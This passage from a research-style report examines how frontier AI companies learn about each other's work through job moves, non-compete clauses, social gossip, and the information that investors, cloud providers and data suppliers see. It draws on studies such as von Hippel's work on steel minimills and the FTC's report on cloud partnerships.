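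How much a researcher knows also depends on how the old employer organised its work. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) traced the movement of AI workers among about 16,000 American firms and found that workers from "flat and lean" organisations transferred richer knowledge, because they had become more versatile generalists. The study concerns ordinary firms and not secrets about unreleased models, but it gives some reason to think that compartmentalisation limits what departing researchers can pass on.

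### Evidence from the chip industry

The best-known evidence that knowledge moves with engineers comes from semiconductors. *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (Almeida and Kogut, 1999) examines where inventors worked when their patents cited important semiconductor patents. A citation is a patent's reference to an earlier invention. If knowledge spread equally well over any distance, inventors near the original company would be no more likely to cite its patent than comparable inventors elsewhere.

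Nearby inventors cited such patents disproportionately, but only in certain regions, above all Silicon Valley. Almeida and Kogut then followed the careers of major patent holders and found that the holders' moves between firms influenced how knowledge spread locally. It helped a firm to be in a place where engineers changed jobs, as being close to a rival was apparently not enough.

Almeida's doctoral thesis, *The localization of technological knowledge in the international semiconductor industry*, found that knowledge about designing chips spread locally, but found no such effect for knowledge about manufacturing them. Manufacturing knowledge may still have spread, because the method compares nearby inventors with distant ones and would show no local effect if the knowledge had reached both groups equally.

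These findings are only partial evidence about how AI companies learn of each other's progress, because a patent citation measures the use of a published invention, not knowledge of what a rival has yet to release. An engineer who moved from one chip company to another might have helped the new employer build on twenty old patents while knowing nothing about the old employer's next product. Citations also appear long after the work they refer to, so they cannot be used to measure how much advance notice anyone had.

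The cause is also uncertain. Where engineers often change jobs, they also have friends at other companies and trade know-how informally, so some of the knowledge that seems to have moved with an engineer may have passed between people who didn't change jobs. Citations don't always show what an inventor knew, either, because patent examiners add some of them.

The findings probably carry over to tacit knowledge at AI companies. Anyone could read a semiconductor patent, yet chip companies seem to have benefited from hiring people who had worked with the technology. AI companies publish much less about their methods, so a recruit from a rival should be worth at least as much to them. The inference is weak for release dates, unreleased capabilities and plans, which patents do not record.

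### Non-compete clauses in California and Britain

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for a set time after leaving. California does not enforce these clauses, which may help explain why engineers there change jobs so readily.

Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer tested that explanation in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), using survey data on college-educated men. Men in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than men in computer clusters outside California, and about as often as men in California's other computer clusters, which suggests that state law plays a part. But outside the computer industry, men in California changed jobs no more often than men elsewhere, so the law may permit rapid movement without being enough to cause it.

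The study measured job moves, not what anyone learned from them. Fallick and colleagues do note a drawback that depends on such learning. Job-hopping brings talent to the firms with the best innovations, but it also weakens each firm's incentive to invest in new knowledge, because employees can take that knowledge to a competitor.

Google DeepMind is based in London, and English courts will enforce a non-compete that is no broader than reasonably necessary to protect the employer's legitimate interests. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, relays reports that DeepMind was holding some AI researchers to six- to 12-month non-competes. It kept paying their normal salaries while they had no active work.

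A non-compete of that length protects plans much better than skills. Major Gemini releases come about four months apart, so a researcher who waits a year will miss roughly three, and by then rivals can read about most of what the researcher knew of DeepMind's schedule. The researcher will still have most of their skill at training models. A non-compete also restricts only where people work. While waiting one out, they can still meet friends from other companies, although they must keep their old employer's secrets.

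DeepMind still loses researchers to rivals. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI together hired 60% of those who left recently. Zeki's figures do not separate staff in Britain from those in California, so they cannot show how many people the clauses delayed or deterred.

In California, companies have to rely more on money to keep researchers. OpenAI reportedly offered some researchers retention bonuses of more than $2 million, and additional shares worth $20 million or more, to stop them from joining a start-up founded by its former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

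Secrecy can also drive researchers away. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind was delaying some strategically sensitive papers by six months to keep competitors from benefiting. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that DeepMind's loss of researchers coincided with its stricter publication rules, and Zeki's researchers think the rules may have made DeepMind less appealing to scientists. If they are right, DeepMind kept some findings out of journals but lost more researchers to competitors. The timing is only suggestive, because rivals were also offering very high pay, and several current and former employees described low morale.

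### What a departure reveals about the company

Outsiders also often treat a resignation itself as a sign that something is wrong at the company. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost more than 5% of its market value on the Monday after Shazeer and Jumper announced their moves. Kahn attributes the fall to their departures, although markets worldwide were also falling around that time. Neither researcher had publicly given a reason for leaving.

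Kahn, who has interviewed Jumper many times, doubted that Jumper would have left unless Anthropic offered a better scientific opportunity. This is an informed guess, but Anthropic and OpenAI were both expected to go public at the time, which gave researchers a financial reason to join them even if Google's work was going well.

Lilian Weng's departure from Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, is also hard to interpret. She was the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, which might suggest that the company was failing. Weng said that being a co-founder was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, according to Axios, news broke that she was returning to OpenAI. These facts are compatible with each other, and outsiders can learn little from them about Thinking Machines' models.

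Pay is another possible explanation. Most start-ups of this kind cannot match the cash that Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer, according to Fortune (2026), and researchers may see their stock options as riskier. Other researchers move to get more computing power, or more influence over what a company builds. A rival would want to know if a company was short of computing power, but an outsider can seldom tell which of these reasons made a researcher leave.

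A single departure is usually weak evidence that a company's research is going badly. Suppose a company with many well-known researchers has an 80% chance of losing at least one of them in a given month if its research is going badly, and a 60% chance if it is going well. The likelihood ratio is about 1.3, so a rival that already thought there was a 30% chance of trouble should raise its estimate only to about 36%.

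A prominent researcher's exit can prompt others, so several departures in a row may be less informative than they appear. If Adler and Pritzel left DeepMind because Jumper did, the three moves together are little more informative than Jumper's alone. Treating them as three separate judgements on DeepMind would resemble common-source error.

Departure statistics don't rely on a few famous names, but people can still misread them. Nolan reports a "net loss" for DeepMind in large language models and multimodal systems because 19.2% of the past year's leavers specialised in them, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. Yet DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left. At that rate, 100 departures would remove about 19 of these specialists, while 200 arrivals would bring in about 31. The newcomers might be less experienced, so DeepMind could still have lost expertise. But a rival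 that thought the "net loss" meant fewer people working on language models at DeepMind would probably have been wrong, and might have overestimated how much time it had.

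## Insiders' accounts of friendships and gossip in the Bay Area

Most of the evidence about what researchers tell their friends at rival companies comes from people in the field describing their own circle, and from reporters who have talked to them. These accounts explain fairly well how news travels between companies, but they are much less useful for judging how often the news is right, since few people record gossip that turned out to be wrong.

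### A small circle

Industry insiders told Fortune (2025) that fewer than 1,000 researchers worldwide were qualified to build the most advanced language models. Companies keep paying to recruit what Axios calls "the same small circle of people", so a researcher at one company has often worked with researchers at the others.

*Mark Zuckerberg's Secret List of Top AI Talent to Poach* (2025), a Wall Street Journal story, describes a circle of AI researchers who all knew each other, many of whom Meta was trying to hire. While they considered Meta's offers, they traded information, found out who else was going, and privately estimated Meta's chances of winning the AI race. Some had lived with researchers from rival companies in shared houses in San Francisco, where they discussed papers that might point to the next breakthrough. Noahpinion, a blog by the economics writer Noah Smith, also describes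 a small subculture of youngish people around the AI industry who often live in such houses.

These friendships can outlast several jobs. Tim Brooks and Bill Peebles were doctoral students together at Berkeley, then led the team behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Brooks later left for Google DeepMind, while Peebles stayed. Each then had a friend at a rival company who would understand a technical remark at once, though nothing in this account suggests that either revealed a secret.

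Outsiders who mix with researchers also describe a lot of talk. In *What It Takes to Compete in AI with the Latent Space Podcast*, Schneider and Hauser (2024) asked Shawn Wang, who runs a small AI firm and co-hosts that podcast, how unpublished knowledge gets out of frontier companies. "Honestly, just San Francisco parties," Wang said. People talk because they studied or worked together. Wang gave the example of George Hotz, a guest who had revealed details of GPT-4's internal design on the podcast. Even so, Wang described what outsiders knew about that design as "rumors and hints". A podcaster can notice what reaches outsiders but is poorly placed to know whether OpenAI's rivals had heard it earlier.

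Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI until April 2024, wrote in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that thousands of people at the leading companies had access to the most important secrets, and that people talked about them at San Francisco parties. He knew OpenAI's habits firsthand but probably knew the other companies' less well. He was also arguing that the companies had to protect their secrets from China, which gave him a reason to stress the leaks. He does not name any secret that a particular rival learned at a party.

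By early 2026, some observers thought that ideas hardly stayed secret. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for State of AI in 2026*, Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, predicted that no company would have technology that the others lacked, because researchers change employers so often. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that builds open models, agreed that ideas flow freely but thought that what a company does with them depends on its culture and effort. Both were judging from outside the companies. They could see that rival models were similar, but this might also happen if companies read the same papers or made the same discoveries separately.

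Safety researchers form a circle of their own. The Guardian's *The office block where AI ‘doomers’ gather to predict the apocalypse* describes a building in Berkeley where many of them work. They move between companies, governments and non-profits. Tomek Korbak worked at Anthropic, Jasmine Wang at the UK's AI Security Institute and Mikita Balesni at the research group Apollo before all three joined OpenAI. According to their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they had already started a position paper with people across the industry on monitoring how models reason.

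Buck Shlegeris, who belongs to this circle, reports that researchers met through safety work usually pass on only what their employers would approve of, while other researchers occasionally volunteer what seem to be important trade secrets. One might expect the safety researchers to leak the most, because they have a moral reason to share what they know. Shlegeris would have reason to protect safety colleagues by saying this, but also makes the unflattering admission that other friends share secrets.

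### What is a job at an AI company worth in information?

In a 2026 post, Shlegeris estimated how useful inside information is for learning things that help AI go well. The post compares a job at a frontier AI company, with the private information that normally comes with it, to a crystal ball showing everything Shlegeris would otherwise know *n* months from now. Shlegeris judged the two equally useful when *n* is about 2.5.

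The crystal ball shows semi-public information, including rumours, but not every company's secrets. Shlegeris is also already well informed from talking to company researchers all the time, so the answer would differ for someone with fewer friends in the industry. Company staff Shlegeris asked gave a similar median answer, but Shlegeris did not survey them systematically and says the figure is very uncertain.

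The post considers three kinds of information:

- Safety work is where insiders gain most. They know how their company trains models to behave well, which problems come up and how managers react to them. Shlegeris's main example is character training, which shapes a model's personality. Some employees said that inside information had moderately changed their view of the risks, while others said it had made little difference.
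- Capabilities come second. Employees once had months of private knowledge about models such as GPT-4, but competition now pushes companies to release models soon after training and testing them. Even when Anthropic held back its model Mythos, it published test results a month after starting to use it internally.
- Algorithms matter least. Models that anyone can download are not far behind the best private ones, despite having less computing power and worse data, so Shlegeris doubts that the companies have many valuable secret methods. One exception was a disappointment. OpenAI's staff seem to have known well before outsiders that more reinforcement learning on long tasks would not be enough for massive gains.

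A rival would probably rank this information differently, caring less about how a competitor shapes its model's personality and more about which methods work or have failed. The estimate is an informed guess about information useful for safety, and does not measure what rivals know or how much advance notice they get. An employee learns one company's secrets but has to wait for news of the others like everyone else.

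Shlegeris writes in the post that some AI companies "are pretty good at tracking the rumors about their competitors", and often gets "great gossip" about one company from friends at another. This testimony is useful because Shlegeris talks to staff at several companies, but Shlegeris does not say which companies track rumours well, how they do it or how often the rumours are true. Shlegeris also thinks that relatively little was ever common knowledge across frontier companies without being public. If that is right, either gossip between companies includes few important secrets or it soon spreads to everyone else.

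Readers commenting on the post challenged the estimate. One thought that far more information flows between the companies than from the companies to developers of open models. That would mean rivals know much that even a well-connected outsider doesn't. But the commenter could not explain why open models had then kept up so well. Perhaps their developers were training them on the private models' answers, or the secrets did not matter much.

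Another commenter denied that open models had kept up, arguing that they look better than they are because their developers concentrate on coding and similar tasks and do less to keep test questions out of the training data. This objection weakens Shlegeris's argument that secret methods are worth little, but the commenter agreed with that conclusion and thought the private companies were ahead mainly because of computing power.

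Other comments suggest 2.5 months is too low. People inside a company may be working on an idea years before anyone knows whether it will succeed, and a researcher who can run experiments there learns more than one who only reads about them. But employees who believe their company has the answer may ignore good work elsewhere. One reader pointed out that companies already publish a fair amount about character training, which would shrink the advantage Shlegeris considers most important.

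### Why rivals' employees help each other

Shivon Zilis kept up her friendships at OpenAI partly to keep information flowing to Musk, but most of the people in these accounts don't seem to be gathering intelligence for anyone. The best-known explanation for why they talk comes from a study of American minimills, which make steel from scrap. For *Cooperation Between Rivals* (1988, first published in 1987), the MIT innovation researcher Eric von Hippel interviewed managers at the four largest producers and at six others picked at random from an industry listing.

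All ten firms said they routinely traded technical know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would call someone at another firm, often a person they had met at a conference. Some firms trained a competitor's workers for free or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment. Managers approved of the trading.

The engineers withheld information that seemed vital to their own firm, and they preferred to help people who could return the favour. A manager at Bayou Steel said that how much they exchanged "depends on what the other guy knows". Nobody kept a tally of favours, but those who received help felt a strong obligation to repay it.

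Von Hippel used a model to explain when trading know-how pays. In it, two firms each have one piece of know-how that the other lacks. A piece earns a firm *R* when both firms have it, and *R* + Δ*R* when only that firm does.

| What the firms do | First firm earns | Second firm earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both share | 2*R* | 2*R* |
| Neither shares | *R* + Δ*R* | *R* + Δ*R* |
| Only the first shares | *R* | 2*R* + Δ*R* |

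Both firms do better by sharing than by keeping quiet if *R* is greater than Δ*R*. For example, if two mills each have a different trick, and each trick saves a mill $100,000 when both use it and an extra $30,000 when only one does, each mill saves $200,000 by sharing and $130,000 by keeping quiet. In any single exchange, a firm would gain even more by taking the other's trick and giving nothing back. But engineers expect to need help again, and people stop helping someone who never returns a favour.

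If keeping the trick secret were worth an extra $300,000, each mill would earn $400,000 from secrecy but still only $200,000 from sharing, so the model predicts that the mills would stop trading. Aerospace engineers described a similar pattern to von Hippel and his students. They usually shared know-how freely, but when the competition for a big government contract approached, they stopped sharing anything that might affect the contract until the government had awarded it.

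For the most valuable AI secrets, Δ*R* is probably much larger than *R*. If only one company knows how to train a better AI system, it can win customers and investors for months. If AI researchers behave as the model predicts, they should help each other with ordinary engineering problems and keep quiet about major discoveries. A frontier company is nearly always preparing its next release, so it is in much the same position as an aerospace firm with a bid pending.

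Quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to trade in financial markets, do keep secrets of this kind. People at these firms told Aschenbrenner that an hour's conversation with a competitor could wipe out their firm's advantage. Their secrecy fits von Hippel's model.

Aschenbrenner and Shlegeris both describe AI researchers giving away valuable information. This is probably because researchers and their employers have different interests. When a researcher tells a friend about a new method, the company bears most of the loss, while the researcher may gain a favour, a reputation for being well informed or a better chance of a job. The same thing happened in the steel industry. One minimill was earning an extra $140 a ton from a shape that no other minimill could roll, until its production staff infuriated its sales department by explaining the method to a competitor at a trade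 meeting. Von Hippel saw a limit to such sharing, because nobody wants to hire someone known for betraying secrets.

Employees risk less harm to their own company when they share gossip about a third one. An Anthropic researcher who tells a friend at Meta something about OpenAI does Anthropic very little harm and may hear something useful in return. Von Hippel pointed out that traders could also pass on know-how they had received from others, and would do best to do so quickly, while it was still new to the listener. That may be why Shlegeris hears so much about one company from friends at another. It also makes it likely that several people's accounts will repeat a single source's mistake.

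The steel study is a limited guide to AI because its sample was small and von Hippel could not check what managers said about their own trading. It was also about production methods, so it better explains why engineers solve problems together than why people gossip about a rival's next release. More recently, the Duke University economist Evgenii Fadeev has presented evidence that knowledge moves between firms through their business relationships, and not simply "in the air", which raises doubts about how much leaks out through casual contact.

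### DeepSeek and the limits of the network

Bay Area gossip is mostly about companies whose employees belong to the same social circle. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of a hedge fund, was outside that circle. In December 2024 it released V3, which, according to Shlegeris, surprised even employees of American AI companies. In January 2025 it released R1, which reasons at length before answering. Lex Fridman said on his podcast that R1 had "surprised everyone" by performing at or near the level of the best models, allegedly with much less computing power. V3 had been public for weeks by then, but it had not fully prepared people for R1.

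Yet there had been public signs that DeepSeek was good. Shawn Wang called it "surprisingly good" in the interview that Schneider and Hauser published in August 2024. The interview seems to have taken place some months earlier, since the speakers were still waiting for Llama 3, which Meta released that April. Wang thought DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers were as good as the major American ones. DeepSeek says little about itself, but it publishes technical reports describing how its models work.

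So people were surprised partly because they hadn't paid attention to published work. Gossip may have made this worse, because a researcher who hears news about OpenAI or Google every week can easily feel well informed about the whole field. A commenter on Shlegeris's post made a similar point about established companies in general, which often knew about the start-ups that later challenged them but considered them irrelevant.

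DeepSeek's position outside the circle is unlikely to fully explain the surprise. Jordan Schneider, one of the interviewers, was struck by how many people were speaking Mandarin at NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, so Chinese and American researchers had plenty of chances to talk. It is also unclear how widespread the surprise was, since Shlegeris and Fridman were giving their impressions and some companies may have been following DeepSeek closely without telling anyone.

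Friends inside a company can't always predict how people will react to its products. According to Shlegeris, the reaction to ChatGPT surprised even people who had worked on it. A rival with a perfect source at OpenAI in the autumn of 2022 might have learned the launch date and still not have foreseen that reaction.

### How companies restrict talk

Companies have become more careful. In 2024 Aschenbrenner complained that anyone could learn secrets by looking through the office windows. A year later, according to Dow Jones, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI were working on separate floors with restricted access, often with the blinds drawn. Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's start-up, asked job candidates to leave their phones in a signal-blocking container. Anthropic once invited an FBI agent to warn employees about foreign spies.

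Companies can limit what employees are able to tell their friends by compartmentalising information. Aschenbrenner estimated that only dozens of people at a company need the details of how to implement a given breakthrough, though more need to know the basic idea. Compartmentalisation therefore probably protects code and detailed methods better than it protects the fact that something works.

Companies also seem to have compartmentalised information fairly loosely. When Shlegeris wrote, a technical employee still learned more than half of what the chief executive knew and a well-connected outsider didn't, so an ordinary researcher could be a very good source.

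A company may give a team a separate office for reasons other than protecting secrets. In *Meta’s new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company*, Tan (2025) reports that Zuckerberg put Meta's new AI researchers in their own space beside his office. Two people familiar with the decision said he wanted to keep them away from the company's bureaucracy. An "us-versus-them mentality" developed between the new team and Zuckerberg's longtime lieutenants, which is one drawback of dividing a company this way.

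Companies also look for leakers. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT* relays an account from one person familiar with the practice. When a news story about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search company documents and employees' emails and Slack messages. It then suggests which files or conversations contained the information and who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way. Because the method starts with a news story, it is of little use against gossip that never reaches a reporter.

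OpenAI has fired several researchers over the handling of information. In April 2024, Woo and Palazzolo reported that it had fired Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking, though it was unclear what they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner disputes the allegation, according to the encyclopedia entry *Leopold Aschenbrenner*.

The dismissals of Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Balesni in the autumn of 2026 caused a bigger dispute. On 1 October an OpenAI spokesperson told CBS News that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared the information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*,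 2026).

Korbak and colleagues replied in the open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that they had acted within "the working norms of the time", which encouraged staff to draw on the expertise of independent safety organisations. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. The three said their abrupt dismissal had left former colleagues afraid to speak. They also told NPR, in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denied this.

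Neither side has said that a rival learned anything, but the case is likely to affect other employees, who may now wonder whether a conversation that used to be normal could get them fired. The most cautious people will probably stop talking first. If Shlegeris is right about who leaks, these are safety researchers, who were mostly sharing things their employers didn't mind, while people already willing to reveal trade secrets may carry on.

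### If one company pulls ahead

Shlegeris expects inside information to become less valuable in the short term, because competition forces companies to release models quickly. But this could reverse if one company gets well ahead, for example because its AI systems are speeding up its own research. That company would then face less pressure to release its best models and could keep them for internal use. Shlegeris writes that model releases might slow down and "gossip might dry up". Each month of private knowledge would also be more valuable, because much more would happen in a month.

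Von Hippel's study partly supports this prediction. One company, Quanex, refused to trade know-how or allow visits to its plant. It said it had nothing to learn from the other minimills, although some of them disagreed. This belief may not have been its only reason, because Quanex also saw itself as competing with makers of specialty steel, among whom secrecy was normal. A leading AI company would have a similar reason to stop trading, since its rivals could offer it little in return and its own secrets would be more valuable than ever.

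By Raschka's argument, in contrast, as long as researchers keep changing employers, some of them will take the leading company's ideas with them, whatever its policy on talking. But a company that is clearly ahead may find it easier to keep its staff, and if AI systems do more of its research, fewer people may need to know how the work is done.

Rivals would find it hard to interpret silence from such a company. It might go quiet because it was far ahead, had tightened its rules after a leak, or had nothing new to report. A rival that relied on gossip would lose its main source of information about the leader just when a wrong guess could do the most damage.

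## Contracts and official inquiries: what investors, cloud providers and suppliers see

Frontier AI companies have to raise money and rent computers, so investors and suppliers learn a good deal about them even if their staff never gossip. These investors and suppliers need to know how much to build and whether the company can pay. Several of these investors and suppliers also develop AI models or own shares in a rival.

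### Who invests in, supplies and competes with whom

Anthropic's business ties are the best documented, because it had to describe its partners when it applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026. It rents computing power from four companies that also build models.

| Company | What Anthropic has agreed to pay for computing | Other ties | Its own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | owns shares in Anthropic | Gemini |
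| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | owns shares in Anthropic | Nova |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI | Phi |
| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, under the first agreements | owns xAI | Grok |

Anthropic owes the first three sums even if it doesn't use the capacity, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The SpaceX figure comes from SpaceX's prospectus, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes. The total may be far larger. In *Who's getting Anthropic's compute spending?*, Bishop (2026) counts more than $750 billion in computing deals, with more going to Google's chips and SpaceX than to Amazon or Microsoft.

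SpaceX is the most surprising supplier of computing capacity to Anthropic, because it owns a rival AI company. It bought Elon Musk's xAI in February 2026, as Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports. Three months later, Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. According to SpaceX's prospectus, Anthropic is also a customer at a second site, Colossus 2, where xAI was training Grok 5. It had at first seemed that xAI would keep that site to itself. Google has also bought capacity from xAI, according to Willison.

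Microsoft has backed OpenAI since 2019 and joined Anthropic's funding round in February 2026. So did the chipmaker Nvidia and the venture capital firms Sequoia and Founders Fund, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Finalizes $30 Billion Funding at $380 Billion Value* (2026). All three have also invested in OpenAI.

A rival that read only one company's filings would miss some of these ties. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. For example, Akamai's filings name Anthropic, but Anthropic's prospectus does not name Akamai, a cloud company to which it has committed about $11.6 billion.

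### What each partner can see

An investor sees a company's finances and some of its plans, particularly if its payments to the company depend on results. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). To do so, Google has to know the targets and whether Anthropic has met them. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, along with chip prices and the amounts of capacity on which Amazon's funding depends.

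Some of the terms limit investors' influence. Amazon's stake cannot exceed 12%, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that its strategic business partners mostly hold non-voting shares. Shareholders without votes can still read revenue reports, however.

A cloud provider sees how much capacity a customer wants, and when and where. It can infer something about the customer's plans from a large order, but not what the resulting model will be able to do. SpaceX may learn more about demand for Claude than about Anthropic's next model, because Anthropic said the Colossus 1 capacity would directly serve its paying subscribers. Some information about that demand was already public. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei told a developer conference that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth but got 80-fold growth, and had "difficulties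 with compute" as a result. SpaceX, a competitor, also has a small advantage in timing. It would be among the first to hear if Anthropic decided to leave, because either side must give 90 days' notice to end the agreements.

Chip suppliers can get more notice than that. On 31 March 2026 Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt instead of cash as rent for chips. The contract became public on 26 October, so Broadcom had known for almost seven months how Anthropic would pay for a large part of its expansion.

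A partner with research rights may see a company's methods, which rivals otherwise learn mainly by hiring its staff. Under the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft had rights until 2030 at the latest to OpenAI's confidential research methods and to models that OpenAI intended only for internal use.

The information a contract entitles a company to receive differs from the information its staff might pass on. A cloud engineer who knows that a customer wants 50,000 chips by March could tell a friend in one sentence, in breach of the contract. But the engineer probably couldn't explain how the customer trains its models, even if the cloud provider has a legal right to that information, because only a few colleagues would have studied it.

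### The FTC's study of three partnerships

The fullest evidence of what cloud providers see comes from *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law. In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to answer questions and hand over documents about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The companies supplied material until September 2024.

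Staff could therefore read contracts, strategy papers and board meeting notes not written for the public. But they removed names and combined findings to protect trade secrets, so readers often cannot tell which company a finding describes. A finding about "at least one" partnership may apply to only one of the three.

The documents confirm that providers saw their partners' finances. At least one provider looked at its partner's weekly revenue trends and had its customer numbers, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. One provider wrote that its partnership gave it a "multi-year crystal ball" for judging what infrastructure AI would need. By comparison, the foresight in Shlegeris's estimate covered only about two and a half months.

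At least one partnership entitled the cloud provider to advance notice of the developer's important decisions. Another effectively prevented the developer from releasing a new model on its own before the model was available on the partner's cloud. The provider must prepare for such a launch, so a few of its employees would know the date before the public did, though the staff do not say how long before.

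Access to methods varied more. Several partnerships gave the provider some of the developer's core technology. In the early stages of one partnership, the provider listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" among what the two might share. At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other, and a company called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. This arrangement could pass tacit knowledge to a competitor without anyone changing jobs.

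Providers used their partnerships in different ways. One saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models were competitive, and as a way to learn how to build frontier models. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. But executives at one provider agreed that it made little sense to pay for the same work twice, so they treated the partnership as an alternative to developing models themselves. In that case, seeing a leading developer's work up close may have made the provider less inclined to race. Owning part of a competitor can also make a company less worried about that competitor's progress.

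Cloud providers also learn about other developers because they run marketplaces where customers can choose among many companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell their models through the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*. FTC staff found that at least one provider compared how often customers used its own models and other companies' models, and based business decisions on the comparison. Usage data shows a provider which released models are popular but doesn't cover unreleased ones.

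People have drawn opposite conclusions from the study. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said in an FTC press release that such partnerships can "reveal sensitive information that can undermine fair competition". The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* argued that the report contained no disturbing findings. *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2025) records that two commissioners dissented in part. The documents give some support to both views. They show that providers had access to valuable secrets, and the staff repeatedly say that providers could use these to compete with their partners. But the staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and they did not report a case in which a provider passed one developer's secrets to another. One company's documents mention the risk that providers would end up "cloning" their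 partners' research, but that does not show that any provider did so.

Later official findings add little on this point. In March 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided against a full merger investigation into Microsoft and OpenAI because Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI, so it did not need to decide what Microsoft's staff knew.

The FTC's evidence is also more than two years old. Since then Anthropic has added Microsoft and SpaceX as suppliers, and Microsoft has revised its terms with OpenAI. The study is therefore a better guide to the kinds of access such contracts give than to which company has which access today.

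### Does a cloud provider's employee count as an insider?

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it responds, and anyone who copied them could run the model. When customers use Claude through a cloud provider, the provider's machines process Claude's weights.

In a 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised strong protection for its model weights against several kinds of attacker, including corporate espionage teams. It made an exception for "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined as insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access.

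A critic outside Anthropic argued that the company could not be keeping this promise, because an espionage team at Amazon, Google or Microsoft could gain access to the machines if an executive there approved a theft. The critic also argued that Anthropic could not rely on the exception for "insiders", since most people would take the word to mean Anthropic's own employees. By the critic's estimate, counting cloud staff as insiders would extend the exception to 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers of the policy would have expected 50 to 100.

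Two Anthropic employees replied. One wrote that the company applied the same security standard wherever it deployed its models, including on cloud platforms, but declined to discuss particular partners. The other said the policy did not cover the critic's scenario, because anyone with authorised access was an insider, whoever employed them. This employee also disputed the numbers, saying that more people would have authorised access to the weights at Anthropic than at its partners. But the employee was unsure why the policy referred to access to systems instead of weights, and promised to push for clearer wording. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

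The critic was right that the wording was unclear, but the theft seems unlikely. Others pointed out that it would be a serious crime and could do a cloud company far more harm than good. The critic largely agreed, guessing there was a 6% chance that any of the three would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. Nobody in the exchange claimed it had happened. A provider that only wants to know how fast Anthropic is growing doesn't need to steal anything, because it can see that in its own sales records.

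### Scale AI's customers

AI developers often pay outside firms to recruit people who write and rank training examples. These firms learn which skills a developer is trying to teach its model, because each order has to describe the task. An order for thousands of marked accounting exercises, for instance, would suggest that the developer wants its next model to be better at accounting.

In June 2025 Meta paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest of these suppliers, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Within days Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Google planned to stop using Scale. Google was Scale's largest customer and had expected to spend about $200 million with it that year. According to Reuters, Meta's rivals feared Scale's work would expose their research priorities. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, though it said it had begun to do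 so before the deal. Scale promised to protect its customers' information and said it remained independent.

If Reuters was right, Google was willing to disrupt a large supply of training data to keep its rival Meta from seeing what it ordered. Because leaving Scale cost Google money, this is good evidence that Google thought a supplier could see a lot, but it doesn't show that Meta learned anything. Other data suppliers also had reason to encourage the worry, because they stood to win Scale's customers.

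Wang's move would have been hard to guard against. Scale could stop Meta's staff from opening its files, but its former chief executive would still know which companies had placed large orders and for what.

### Information barriers and limits on investors

Companies that hold several competitors' secrets usually say they rely on information barriers, which are rules that separate the people who know a client's secrets from colleagues who could use them. Banks have long depended on these barriers. Michael Parekh (2026), a technology writer who used to work at Goldman Sachs, notes that Goldman had the leading role in the planned share offerings of Anthropic, SpaceX and OpenAI. One bank could therefore have held the unpublished accounts of three rivals at once. A cloud provider that trains its own models needs a similar barrier between the staff who train them and the staff who serve an outside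 AI developer.

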